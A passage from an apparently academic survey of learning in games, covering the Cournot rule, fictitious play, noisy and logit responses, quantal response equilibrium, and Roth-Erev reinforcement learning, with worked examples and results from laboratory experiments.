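In the coordination games above, the Cournot rule predicts too little movement. Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1994), in *Selection Dynamics, Asymptotic Stability, and Adaptive Behavior*, designed a game in which it predicts far too much. Five players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The closer a player's number is to ωM(1 − M), the more the player earns, where M is the group's median and ω is a constant that the experimenters set. The best response to a median of M is therefore

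$$b(M) = \omega M(1-M).$$

The game has two equilibria, one with everyone at 0 and one with everyone at 1 − 1/ω. Near the second, the slope of the best response is 2 − ω. With ω = 2.4722, the slope is about −0.47, so under the Cournot rule a median slightly above the equilibrium is followed by one about half as far below it, and play settles. With ω = 3.86957, the slope is −1.87, so a small error is followed by one nearly twice as large in the opposite direction, and the rule produces a chaotic path, which neither settles nor repeats.

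Players might instead respond to the average of all past medians. The experimenters called this an inertial rule, and it amounts to fictitious play applied to the median. The table gives the medians each rule predicts at ω = 3.86957 after a first median of 0.5.

| Round | Cournot rule | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.415 | 0.742 |
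| 5 | 0.939 | 0.742 |
| 6 | 0.221 | 0.742 |

The averaging rule reaches the equilibrium of 0.742 almost at once. Suppose the average of the first t medians is slightly above equilibrium, by d. The next median is 1.87d below equilibrium, but it has a weight of only 1/(t + 1) in the new average. The error becomes d(t − 1.87)/(t + 1), which is smaller than d in every round.

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio ran six sessions with ω = 3.86957 and two with ω = 2.4722. In all eight, nearly all players quickly settled on the equilibrium at 1 − 1/ω. Both rules predict this for the two sessions with the lower ω, but only the averaging rule generally predicts it for the other six.

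Chen, Duffy and Yeh, in *Equilibrium Selection via Adaptation*, raised several objections to the conclusion that people average. One is that the subjects could pick only whole numbers from 1 to 90, which the experimenters converted to the scale from 0 to 1, with 90 standing for 0 and 1 standing for 1. A median with only 90 possible values has to repeat within 91 rounds, so the Cournot rule cannot produce true chaos. From almost any start, it leads to a cycle of seven medians, which in the subjects' numbers is 53, 6, 72, 34, 10, 59, 12 and then 53 again.

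This objection does little to help the rule, because a cycle with swings that large is as far from the observed play as chaos is. The starting point matters more. The equilibrium is exactly 24 on the subjects' scale, and one of the six sessions opened with a median of 24. The Cournot rule predicts that this group will stay there, and it roughly did, so only the other five sessions are evidence against the rule. The exception is narrow, because from a first median of 25 the rule predicts 22, 28, 17, 39 and 6, and by then the group is in the cycle.

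There are other objections to the averaging rule. The medians in the laboratory fluctuated much more than the smooth path in the table. Players who had seen the same medians also chose different numbers, especially early on, which cannot happen if they all use one deterministic rule. Chen and colleagues proposed a simulation in which players used many different forecasting formulas, and a computer repeatedly selected and recombined the more successful ones. The simulated players also settled near the equilibrium. This shows that players need not think alike to converge, but it is weak evidence that people revise their forecasts in this way.

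The experiment is also a weak test of how long people remember. Under weighted fictitious play, the equilibrium at ω = 3.86957 becomes stable once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.30, so a player who gives the latest median 60 per cent of the weight would still converge to it. The five sessions are therefore good evidence against responding only to the last round, but very little evidence about whether γ is nearer to 0.4 or to 1.

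### Quantity-setting markets

The Cournot rule has a similar problem in the kind of market Cournot devised it for. If price is again 12 minus total output and there are no costs, a firm's best output is half the difference between 12 and the others' total. With n firms, each produces 12/(n + 1) in equilibrium. If every firm starts d above that level and all reply at the same time, each moves to (n − 1)d/2 below it. Output then alternates between above and below equilibrium, and the gap halves each round with two firms, stays the same with three, and grows by half with four.

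With four firms the equilibrium is 2.4 each. If all of them start at 2.5, each then produces 2.25 under the rule, followed by 2.63, 2.06, 2.91 and 1.64. Within a few more rounds all four swing between producing nothing and 6 each, a total twice as large as buyers would take at any positive price. Theocharis published the general result in 1960. Bischi and Kopel (2001) note that later theorists extended the analysis to firms that move only part of the way to the best response or revise their expectations gradually. In this example, the four firms settle at the equilibrium if each closes less than 80 per cent of the gap between its current output and its best response.

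Experiments have given conflicting evidence on whether this instability appears in practice. Cox and Walker (1998), in *Learning to Play Cournot Duopoly Strategies*, set the costs in two kinds of two-firm market so that the Cournot rule was stable in one and unstable in the other. Their subjects learned to play the equilibrium in the stable market but not in the unstable one, as the rule predicts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, used four firms with linear demand and costs, and found no sign of the explosive swings. Markets in which the rule should have been unstable behaved much like markets they had stabilised by adding inertia.

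Rassenti, Reynolds and colleagues (2000), in *Adaptation and Convergence of Behavior in Repeated Experimental Cournot Games*, studied markets with five firms, where the Cournot rule is unstable and fictitious play converges. The individual firms' outputs did not settle at their equilibrium levels, so fictitious play did not describe the outcome well either. Together, the three results suggest that people respond to rivals' output in roughly the right direction but adjust less than the Cournot rule predicts. The results agree only partly, and differences in costs and the number of firms may explain some of the disagreement.

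### Imitation and the fall towards collusion

A firm that does not know the demand curve cannot work out a best response, but it can copy whichever rival earned the most. In a market with one price and equal costs, the highest earner is always the firm with the largest output, as long as the price is above unit cost. Suppose two firms in the example above produce 3 and 5. The price is 4, and they earn 12 and 20. The smaller firm's best response is 3.5, but if it copies its rival it produces 5, and both earn only 10. If firms occasionally experiment with higher outputs, copying spreads each increase until the price falls to unit cost. Vega-Redondo proved a general version of this result in 1997.

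Huck, Normann and Oechssler had tested the idea in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999) by varying what their subjects knew. Subjects who could see their rivals' outputs and profits competed harder, but better information about demand and costs made markets less competitive. *Learning to collude* (Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma, 2006) reviewed this and related work and judged the results ambiguous. Forecasting what rivals would do and responding to it seemed to have more support than imitation, but imitation and simple reinforcement also fitted a good part of the data.

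Their own experiment at the University of York let subjects choose a policy instead of an output. The six policies included the Cournot rule itself and copying the opponent's output. Nine or ten subjects met in pairs for up to 80 trading days, and learned each day how their own profit compared with the average. Cournot equilibrium would have earned each subject 576 a day, and full collusion 648. In eight of the ten sessions, the average profit over the last ten days was 600 or more. Collusion was more common than the Cournot outcome, although subjects could have followed the Cournot rule without calculating anything.

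Most of the earlier market experiments with little information lasted 40 to 60 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran 1,200 rounds by giving subjects four seconds per round and a graphical display. The 72 subjects played in markets of two or three firms, with new rivals after every 400 rounds. They did not know how outputs determined profits, but after each round they saw every firm's output and profit. The table compares their median outputs with three benchmarks.

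| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equilibrium | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Price equal to cost | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

The first 50 rounds reproduced the competitive outcome of the shorter experiments. Output then fell, and in the two-firm markets it went straight past the equilibrium level. The Cournot rule is very stable in this market. If two firms at 4.54 both followed it, they would move to 2.84, then to 3.00, and stay there.

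Friedman and colleagues also estimated how far subjects moved towards the highest output in the market and how far towards their rivals' average. In the first 50 rounds of the three-firm markets, subjects closed about 66 per cent of the gap to the highest output and did not move towards the average. In the last 50 rounds, they closed about 56 per cent of the gap to the average and no longer moved towards the highest output. Behaviour in the two-firm markets changed in the same way, but the estimates for the last rounds were smaller. Some subjects also kept adjusting their output in the same direction after their profit rose and reversed direction after it fell.

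Matching supports collusion, unlike copying the most profitable firm. When two firms produce 0.1 each, both earn 69 points. A firm that switches to its best response of about 1 earns 109 for one round, but the gain disappears if the rival then matches its output. When the first firm cuts its output again, the rival does too. Players can keep matching without knowing the best response. After the experiment, most subjects knew that a firm could profit by breaking a collusive arrangement, but very few knew that the equilibrium output was the best response to itself.

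Subjects who are never told the payoff function cannot apply the Cournot rule from the start, so its early failure is only weak evidence against it. It is more informative that they showed no tendency towards best responses after hundreds of rounds, based on the quiz and on plots of their replies to rivals' outputs. Friedman and colleagues left best response out of the statistical comparison because in simulations it appeared to matter even for artificial players following another rule.

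## Adding noise to best response, 1993 to 1999

Researchers first allowed for deviations by adding a constant error rate to a deterministic rule. Later models made the chance of a mistake depend on how much payoff the player would lose by making it, which changed both the theory of learning and how researchers fitted it to data.

### A constant rate of error

Boylan and El-Gamal (1990), in *Fictitious Play*, used random errors to compare the Cournot rule with fictitious play. In their model, a player follows the rule with probability 1 − ε and picks one of the A available actions at random with probability ε. If the exact rule gives a choice probability q, the model with errors gives it

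$$(1-\varepsilon)\,q + \frac{\varepsilon}{A}.$$

With an error rate ε, a rule gives every choice a probability above zero, so a single deviation no longer ruins its score. The same ε applied to every player and round. People probably differ in how often they slip, and slip less with practice, but a separate error rate for each choice would let either rule fit any data, making it impossible to tell which rule predicts better.

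The data came from nine earlier experiments. In three, by Jack Knott and Gary Miller, pairs played 15-action games for ten rounds. In the other six, by Russell Cooper and colleagues, groups of eleven played three-action coordination games, and each person met every other person twice. To find q, Boylan and El-Gamal simulated 1,000 groups of artificial players who started with random beliefs and followed one of the two rules. They then used Bayes' theorem to update the odds between the rules after each experiment. After all nine, the probability of fictitious play was close to one for most plausible error rates, whatever the starting odds. The published version, *Fictitious Play* (1993), calls fictitious play "impressively more likely" than the Cournot rule.

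One of the coordination games separated the rules especially well. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

| Own choice | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 | Opponent plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 350 | 350 | 700 |
| **2** | 250 | 550 | 650 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Action 3 is dominated by action 1, which pays more whatever the opponent does. Under the Cournot rule, players whose last opponent chose action 2 play 2, and everyone else plays 1. The number of players using action 2 therefore stays the same, at about half the group if starting beliefs are random. Under fictitious play, if nobody has used action 3, action 2 is a player's best response once opponents have used it in more than a third of rounds. With half the group playing 2, most players soon pass that point, and the group converges on action 2, as the subjects did.

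The other results were less uniform. The three games with 15 actions favoured fictitious play, but one coordination game favoured the Cournot rule, and another favoured either rule depending on ε. In two other games, both rules predicted that nearly everyone would choose action 1, but most subjects chose action 2. Bayes' rule still favoured the Cournot rule there, because it can only divide probability between the hypotheses it is given. Boylan and El-Gamal acknowledged that both rules were clearly inadequate for these games.

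Those two games had the same payoffs as two others, except that a pair who both chose action 3 earned 500 each instead of 600. Action 3 is dominated either way, so the change cannot alter the best response to any belief. Yet the subjects moved towards action 1 when the payoff was 600 and towards action 2 when it was 500. Perhaps they expected some people to try action 3 only when it paid a pair more than the 550 each available from action 2. Action 1 is the best reply to action 3, so even a small chance that the other player will choose action 3 makes action 1 more attractive. The simulated players' random starting beliefs did not reflect this reasoning, so the failure may be due to those beliefs rather than to either learning rule.

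The overall conclusion is also less certain than a probability near one suggests. The calculation treated every choice as independent evidence, although people who react to one another make related choices. The model's constant error rate also treats all mistakes as equally likely, so a player who misses the best reply is as likely to pick the worst action as one that pays almost as much as the best. In one of the 15-action games, the replies to an opponent's first action ranged from a gain of 200 pennies to a loss of 625.

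### Deriving the logit rule

Econometricians already had a model in which costly mistakes are rarer. Suppose Row's payoff from each colour includes a random shock, such as a passing hunch, that Row knows and an observer does not. Row picks the colour with the higher total payoff. Let Δ be the expected payoff of Green minus that of Red, before the shocks. Row plays Green when the shock to Red is smaller than Δ plus the shock to Green.

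The logit rule follows if the shocks are independent and each is below x with probability exp(−exp(−λx)), which is a form of the extreme value distribution. If the shock to Green equals x, the chance that the shock to Red is below x + Δ is exp(−exp(−λ(x + Δ))). Averaging this over all values of x gives

$$P(\text{Green}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \lambda e^{-\lambda x}\, e^{-e^{-\lambda x}}\, e^{-e^{-\lambda (x+\Delta)}}\,dx .$$

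Substituting z for exp(−λx) turns the integral into

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-z\left(1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}\right)}\,dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}} .$$

The same steps work with more than two actions. If action a has expected payoff u with subscript a, its probability is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_a}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_b}} .$$

The precision λ measures how strongly choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches an exact best response. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so if λ stays the same, the rule predicts fewer costly mistakes at higher stakes.

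The formula does not reveal where the randomness comes from. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, describe a different player who has no shocks and chooses the probabilities directly. This player pays a cost for concentrating them on a few actions. If y stands for the probabilities, the player maximises

$$\sum_a y_a u_a - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_a y_a \ln y_a ,$$

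and the solution is again the logit rule. Choices that fit the rule could therefore come from changing tastes or from the effort of choosing precisely.

In the colour game, the difference Δ for Row is 5q − 2, where q is the probability Row assigns to Column playing Green. The next table uses the earlier history, in which Column has played Green, Green, Red, Green, Red, to compare a constant 8 per cent chance of picking the wrong colour with the logit rule at λ = 1, with payoffs in points.

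| Row's beliefs | Green's payoff minus Red's | Probability of Green, constant error | Probability of Green, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (Cournot rule) | −2.00 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| γ = 0.5 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| γ = 1 (fictitious play) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Under the logit rule, Cournot beliefs thus give Red a probability of 0.88, but beliefs with γ = 0.5 give it only 0.56, because under those beliefs the two colours are almost equally good. A constant error rate would give Red the same probability in both cases. If Row plays Red, the choice is moderate evidence for Cournot beliefs over fictitious-play beliefs under the logit rule, multiplying the odds by about 3.3. Under exact best responses, the same choice would rule out fictitious play.

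### Stochastic fictitious play

Random payoff shocks also address an old weakness in the theory of fictitious play: only the frequencies of past choices converge. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992 working paper, published in a journal in 1993) gives an example in which this leads to an absurd result. Two players each choose A or B and earn nothing if their choices match. If the choices differ, the player who chose A earns 2 points and the other earns 1. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, each plays A with probability two thirds and expects to earn two thirds of a point.

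Suppose both players follow fictitious play and start with the same beliefs, chosen so that they never face a tie. They then make the same choice as each other in every round and earn nothing. But the share of rounds in which each plays A approaches two thirds, so both believe they are approaching the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps argued that real players would notice a pattern like this. They wanted convergence in players' choice probabilities, not just in the averages of their past choices.

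Exact best responses give players no reason to mix in the proportions that a mixed-strategy equilibrium requires. John Harsanyi had proposed a solution in 1973. He assumed that each player's payoffs contain a small random shock that only that player sees. The player nearly always strictly prefers one action, but the choice looks random to an opponent who cannot see the shock. Harsanyi proved that for almost all payoff tables, play of this kind can approximate any mixed-strategy equilibrium as closely as one likes if the shocks are small enough. Game theorists call this result purification.

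Fudenberg and Kreps let players draw new payoff shocks in every round. Players still base their beliefs on how often the opponent has played each action, and they still choose the action with the highest expected payoff in the current round, including the shock. This model is called stochastic fictitious play. With extreme value shocks, it is equivalent to applying the logit rule to fictitious-play beliefs.

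They proved that in games with two actions each and a single, fully mixed equilibrium, the choice probabilities converge with probability one, given mild conditions on the shocks. The colour game is of this kind. If the record after t rounds shows Row playing Green with frequency p, the next round changes p by (1 − p)/(t + 1) if Row plays Green and by −p/(t + 1) if not. With λ = 1, the average changes in the two players' records are therefore

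$$\frac{1}{t+1}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5q-2)}} - p\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{t+1}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-5p)}} - q\right].$$

If p and q followed these averages exactly, they would spiral inwards to the one point where both expressions are zero, with p at about 0.49 and q at about 0.39. Chance moves the records off this path, but the steps shrink as the record grows, so the deviations eventually average out. The choice probabilities settle along with the beliefs because, under the logit rule, a small change in belief changes them only slightly. When Row's belief moves from 0.39 to 0.41, the probability of Green rises only from about 0.49 to 0.51, whereas an exact best response would switch from always Red to always Green.

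The proof relies on long memory. Under the logit rule with Cournot beliefs, Row plays Green with probability 0.95 after Column's Green and 0.12 after Column's Red, however many rounds they have played. Under noisy weighted fictitious play with γ between 0 and 1, new observations also keep moving the beliefs, though by less. Noise allows behaviour to converge only if each new observation eventually has very little effect on beliefs.

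Hofbauer and Sandholm later extended the convergence result to zero-sum games with any number of actions and to several other classes of games, but noted that stochastic fictitious play can still fail to converge in Shapley's game. The theory is also limited when applied to laboratory play, because Fudenberg and Kreps assumed, in what they called "a fairly unsavory combination", that the same opponents meet repeatedly and yet ignore any influence on each other's later choices.

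### Quantal response equilibrium

In the colour game, stochastic fictitious play settles at a quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined this as a state in which every player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities. Players make mistakes but have correct beliefs about how often everyone else makes them. In the logit version, the equilibrium depends on λ. Solving the two equations for the colour game gives the following probabilities.

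| λ | Row plays Green | Column plays Green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.40 |

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the noise disappears. When a game has several Nash equilibria, following the solution from λ = 0 upwards normally leads to just one of them. McKelvey and Palfrey also estimated λ from several experiments by maximum likelihood, which means they picked the value that made the observed choices most probable.

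For a given λ, quantal response equilibrium makes the same forecast in every round, whatever has happened before, so it is not a learning rule. At λ = 1 it gives Row's Green a probability of 0.49 after any history, while the learning rules in the earlier table give probabilities from 0.12 to 0.73 after the same five choices by Column. It can therefore describe average play well and still miss the dependence on past choices that Brown and Rosenthal found in O'Neill's data. Stochastic fictitious play allows for that dependence and, in games where it converges, explains how players could come to hold correct beliefs.

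Noise also changes the predicted effect of payoffs. Suppose that Row's payoff when both players choose Green rises from 6 to 12. Row's Nash equilibrium probability of Green stays at 0.4, because it has to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs have not changed. Column's probability of Green falls from 0.40 to 0.18. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 1, Row's probability of Green rises from 0.49 to 0.64, as most people would probably expect when the payoff doubles.

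Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, looked for such effects in ten games. In one version of each game, behaviour matched the equilibrium prediction well. When Goeree and Holt changed an important payoff without altering the prediction, behaviour changed substantially. The results support the idea that people respond to payoffs that an exact equilibrium makes irrelevant. They are not evidence about learning, because people played each game only once. Goeree and Holt explained the results by noisy introspection, in which players reason imperfectly about what others will do.

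How strongly a good fit supports quantal response equilibrium depends on how the shocks are restricted. In the colour game, the logit version allows Row's share of Green to lie only between 0.40 and about 0.52, and each λ predicts one share for Row and one for Column, so data could easily contradict it. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved that if researchers can choose any distribution for the shocks, they can make quantal response equilibrium fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. After seeing an earlier version of this argument, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) accepted the need for restrictions and, in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proposed imposing them directly on how choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs.

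### Differences in memory between players

Boylan and El-Gamal had asked which of two rules described everyone. Cheung and Friedman (1997), in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, allowed the rule to differ between people. They fitted a belief-learning model to choices from games with various payoff tables and information conditions. The model's memory parameter corresponds to γ in weighted fictitious play. The model fitted behaviour well across these settings, but the players differed considerably. Fictitious play described some of them well, the Cournot rule described others, and a third group fell in between.

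When Cheung and Friedman made all players share one set of parameters, the model fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. Later work on pooling examined this problem more closely. The colour game shows why the fit suffers. Suppose that half the Row players have γ = 0, the other half have γ = 1, and all use the logit rule with λ = 1. After Column's five choices, 57 per cent of the Row players should play Red on average. A shared γ of 0.5 predicts 56 per cent, which is almost exactly right for the group even though no player has a γ of 0.5.

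However, it predicts individuals' choices hardly better than a coin toss does. Its expected log-likelihood is −0.68 per choice, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss and −0.47 for a model that uses each player's own γ. Someone who estimated γ = 0.5 from such a group would also wrongly infer that the players have medium-length memories, when none of them does. Boylan and El-Gamal's conclusion in favour of fictitious play is therefore compatible with a sizeable minority of people responding mainly to the last round.

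### Beliefs or payoffs received

All these models assume that players forecast what their opponents will do. Mookherjee and Sopher tested that assumption against a simpler one, that players favour the actions that have paid them well. In January 1993 they ran four zero-sum games at the Delhi School of Economics with master's students who had not studied game theory. Ten pairs played each game for 40 rounds, always against the same anonymous opponent. The winner of a round received 5 rupees in two of the games and 10 in the other two, and the loser received nothing. Average earnings were about 150 rupees, when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600. The students had a written record of past play in front of them and several minutes between rounds.

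Two of the games were Rapoport and Boebel's game with an extra, dominated action, which gave each player six actions. The other two also combined three of the original actions into one, leaving four. For each game and role, Mookherjee and Sopher estimated logit equations in which the odds of an action depended on a measure of each action's payoff. Three measures averaged the payoffs a player had actually received from an action over all past rounds, the last five, or only the last. The other three used expected payoffs, based on the opponent's choices over the same periods. Expected payoffs from all past rounds correspond to fictitious play with noise, and those from the last round to a noisy Cournot rule.

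For column players in Game 1, average payoffs received gave a pseudo-R² of 0.23, compared with 0.19 for fictitious-play beliefs and 0.17 for Cournot beliefs. Here the pseudo-R² is the proportion by which a model improves on the log-likelihood of choosing all actions equally often. Whole-session averages generally did better than measures based on recent rounds, which agrees with Boylan and El-Gamal's evidence for long memory. The next table compares the log-likelihoods of the two whole-session measures in all four games.

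| Game | Row, payoffs received | Row, beliefs | Column, payoffs received | Column, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: four actions, 5 rupees | −441.8 | −438.9 | −415.7 | −439.6 |
| 2: six actions, 5 rupees | −543.8 | −526.4 | −502.4 | −526.6 |
| 3: four actions, 10 rupees | −464.1 | −465.6 | −455.9 | −466.1 |
| 4: six actions, 10 rupees | −548.4 | −557.3 | −579.3 | −596.7 |

Payoffs received fitted the data better than beliefs did in six of the eight groups, although the difference was tiny for the Row players in Game 3. Mookherjee and Sopher mention only one exception, the Row players in Game 1, but beliefs also fitted much better for the Row players in Game 2.

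They gave a second reason for doubting the belief models. In several estimates, an action became less likely when its expected payoff rose, which makes no sense if players are trying to best respond. This never happened with payoffs received. But some of these negative estimates may be a statistical problem, because expected payoffs varied much less over a session than payoffs received did, and the expected payoffs of different actions tended to move together. In one group, the estimated effects of two actions' expected payoffs were about +86 and −86, a typical result when the data cannot separate two variables.

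The measure of payoffs received also had an advantage unrelated to learning. Mookherjee and Sopher set the average for an action to zero until the player had used it, so a zero often identified a player who avoided that action and would probably keep avoiding it. Expected payoffs contain no information about a player's own habits. Stable differences between people could therefore explain part of the better fit, although separate constants for each player added little to the models.

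### Dominated actions and higher stakes

The dominated actions provided a more direct test of whether deviations are careless mistakes, because a dominated action is never a best response, whatever the player believes. The table shows what percentage of the students' choices were dominated actions.

| | Prize of 5 rupees | Prize of 10 rupees |
|---|---|---|
| Row, four actions | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| Column, four actions | 3.25 | 4.75 |
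| Row, six actions | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Column, six actions | 0.75 | 3.00 |

If people choose badly because they are not paying attention, they should pay more attention when mistakes cost more. In Game 1, Row players used the dominated action about a third as often as the action that dominates it. Under the logit rule, with the same λ per rupee and similar beliefs, doubling the prize, as in Game 3, should roughly square that ratio, to about one ninth. The ratio in Game 3 was nearly three quarters. A rule with a constant error rate predicts no change, which is closer but doesn't explain the increase.

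The comparison between roles supports payoff-sensitive noise more strongly. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, Row wins 25 per cent of the time with the dominated action and 37.5 per cent with any other action. Column wins 25 per cent with the dominated action and 62.5 per cent with any other. Choosing the dominated action therefore reduces Column's chance of winning by three times as much as Row's, and Column players chose it less often than Row players in all four games.

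It is uncertain whether higher stakes led to more dominated choices. Different students played at each level, and the total increased only from 55 to 88 out of 1,600, a difference that a few people trying the dominated action repeatedly could explain. The stronger evidence against carelessness is that dominated choices did not become less common as the stakes rose.

Students used the dominated actions mostly in the first ten rounds, and later uses tended to come in bunches, unlike independent slips at a constant rate. Mookherjee and Sopher concluded that players were trying out actions and dropping those that paid badly. A belief model can produce the same decline if its noise shrinks with experience, but the decline then comes from the shrinking noise rather than from updated beliefs.

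Forty rounds were too few to show where play would settle. The frequencies of the other actions showed no general movement towards equilibrium, but this does not contradict the convergence theorems for stochastic fictitious play, which concern only the limit. The estimates also differed between the first and second halves of a session, so the fitted equations do not describe a stable process and cannot be projected forward. With about 40 choices per person spread over four or six actions, the data were too sparse to tell reliably whether some students were forming beliefs while others were repeating what had worked.

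## Reinforcement learning models, 1995 to 1999

In Mookherjee and Sopher's games, the payoffs players had received often predicted their next choices better than expected payoffs did. Alvin Roth and Ido Erev went further by leaving beliefs out of their reinforcement learning models. In these models, a player chooses an action more often the higher its past payoffs, without forecasting opponents' choices or looking for a best response. Someone could follow such a rule without seeing the payoff table or even knowing that there is an opponent.

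### The Roth-Erev rule

Each action a has a propensity q, a positive number that serves as a running score. The player chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the total propensity, and then adds the payoff x to the propensity of the action used. All other propensities stay the same:

$$P_t(a)=\frac{q_t(a)}{\sum_b q_t(b)}, \qquad q_{t+1}(a)=q_t(a)+x_t\,\mathbf{1}[a_t=a].$$

Suppose that in the colour game Column plays Green, Green, Red, Green, Red, and Row plays Green, Red, Red, Green, Green, earning 6, 3, 5, 6 and 3. If both propensities start at zero, Green's total is 15 and Red's is 8, so Row plays Green next with probability 15/23, or 0.65. Starting at zero keeps the sums simple, but a real player could not start there, because Red would have no chance of being chosen after the first Green. If both propensities start at 5, the probability of Green is 20/33, or 0.61.

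A reinforcement model's forecast depends on Row's own choices as well as Column's, whereas a belief model's forecast depends only on Column's. If Row had played Red four times and then Green against the same five choices, Red would have earned 14 and Green 3, and the probability of Green would be 0.18 instead of 0.65.

Learning also slows as the totals grow. With totals of 15 and 8, another payoff of 6 from Green raises the probability of choosing Green from 0.65 to 0.72, but with totals of 150 and 80, the same payoff adds less than one percentage point. Roth and Erev wanted a rule with this property because psychologists had long observed that people improve quickly at first and slowly later. In Bush and Mosteller's older learning rule, the steps do not shrink with experience.

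Roth and Erev also considered changes to the basic rule. One is forgetting, in which the player reduces every propensity by a fixed percentage after each round. In the example, a rate of 10 per cent changes the probability of Green only slightly, to 0.66. Forgetting matters more over a long session, because the sum of the propensities stops growing once the amount forgotten each round equals the amount earned. From then on, each new payoff has about the same influence.

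With experimentation, part of each payoff goes to neighbouring actions, such as a slightly higher or lower price. If a tenth of every payoff in the colour game goes to the other colour, the probability of Green falls to 0.62. The neighbours of a successful action therefore always keep some probability. A third change, the cutoff, by contrast, permanently sets any probability below 1 per cent to zero.

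A drawback of the basic rule is that adding the same amount to every payoff changes its predictions, which is not true of any best-response rule. In their later work, Erev and Roth subtracted the lowest possible payoff from every payoff so that losses could not make a propensity negative. Row's lowest payoff in the colour game is 3. If 3 is subtracted from each payoff and propensities start at zero, the five rounds give Green 6 points and Red 2, and the probability of Green rises to 0.75. The subtraction does not change Row's best response to any belief.

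### Three games in the medium term

Roth and Erev tested the rule on three experiments in which players moved one after the other. Each person played ten times in the same role, against different opponents.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 1,000 tokens, and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, make offers for an object worth 1,000 tokens to each of them, and a single seller accepts or rejects the highest offer. In the best-shot game, one player chooses how many units of a public good to provide, and the other sees that number before making the same choice. Both benefit from the larger of the two quantities, and each unit costs its provider 82 cents.

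Game theorists usually analyse such games with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires a best response at every point the game could reach and so rules out a threat to reject a small positive offer. If players care only about their own money, the predicted payoffs are very unequal in all three games. Proposers keep at least 995 of the 1,000 tokens, and so do sellers in the market. In the best-shot game, the first player provides nothing and earns $3.70, while the second provides four units and earns $0.42.

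Play approached this equilibrium in the market and best-shot games but not in the ultimatum game. The experimenters ran the market game in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, and by the tenth round between almost 40 per cent and over 70 per cent of offers were at the highest feasible prices. In the best-shot game, the equilibrium outcome was the most common one by the tenth round. In the ultimatum game, the most common demand in the first round was 500 in all four countries. In the tenth round it was still 500 in Slovenia and the United States, but it was 600 in Israel, and in Japan the most common demands were 550 and 600.

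The simulations reproduced this difference between the games. Roth and Erev simplified each game to a few actions and let artificial players follow the rule from random starting propensities. Simulated market prices rose quickly to the equilibrium, and first players in the best-shot game soon learned to provide nothing. Ultimatum demands stayed far from equilibrium for a very long time. When the simulations started from the propensities observed in each country, play diverged between countries much as it had in the experiments.

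In the best-shot game, a first player who provides four units earns $0.42, so providing nothing earns more on average if the second player responds with four units more than about 11 per cent of the time. But in a simplified ultimatum game over ten units, responders must accept a demand of 9 more than 56 per cent of the time for it to earn more on average than a demand of 5 that they always accept, so proposers soon give up high demands. Responders have little reason to become more willing to accept high demands, because accepting a demand of 9 adds only 1 to their propensity to do so again. Once most demands are 5, a responder who would accept anything earns no more than one who would refuse a demand of 6.

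This account does not assume that players care about fairness, but it does not rule that out. The starting propensities came from real people, so the simulations already included any dislike of unequal offers in the first round. Roth and Erev did not try to explain the first-round differences between countries.

Roth and Erev argued that economists should pay more attention to the medium term, meaning roughly the point where learning begins to slow down. Most theorems about learning concern play after infinitely many rounds, but a model's long-run limit is of little use for predicting a laboratory session if play takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach it. In their ultimatum simulations, play could settle far from the subgame-perfect equilibrium when the learning rule included a cutoff, but could not settle on a single action when it included experimentation. The two versions made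 similar predictions for the period that experimenters could observe, so ten rounds of data could hardly separate them.

Roth and Erev left fictitious play out of the comparison because players could not see one another's full strategies. A proposer whose demand of 600 is rejected does not learn whether the responder would have accepted a demand of 550. But proposers could form beliefs about how often each demand succeeds and respond to those beliefs, so the experiments are not evidence against belief learning in general.

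### Predicting twelve games

Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, put the same idea to a harder test. They collected all the experiments they could find in which people played a game whose only equilibrium was in mixed strategies for at least 100 rounds, and added one of their own, for a total of 12 games. Five followed Suppes and Atkinson's designs, and the others came from Malcolm and Lieberman, O'Neill, Rapoport and Boebel, and Ochs. In the new experiment, ten pairs played one of Suppes and Atkinson's games for 500 rounds without knowing the payoff table, and earned a tenth of a shekel for each success.

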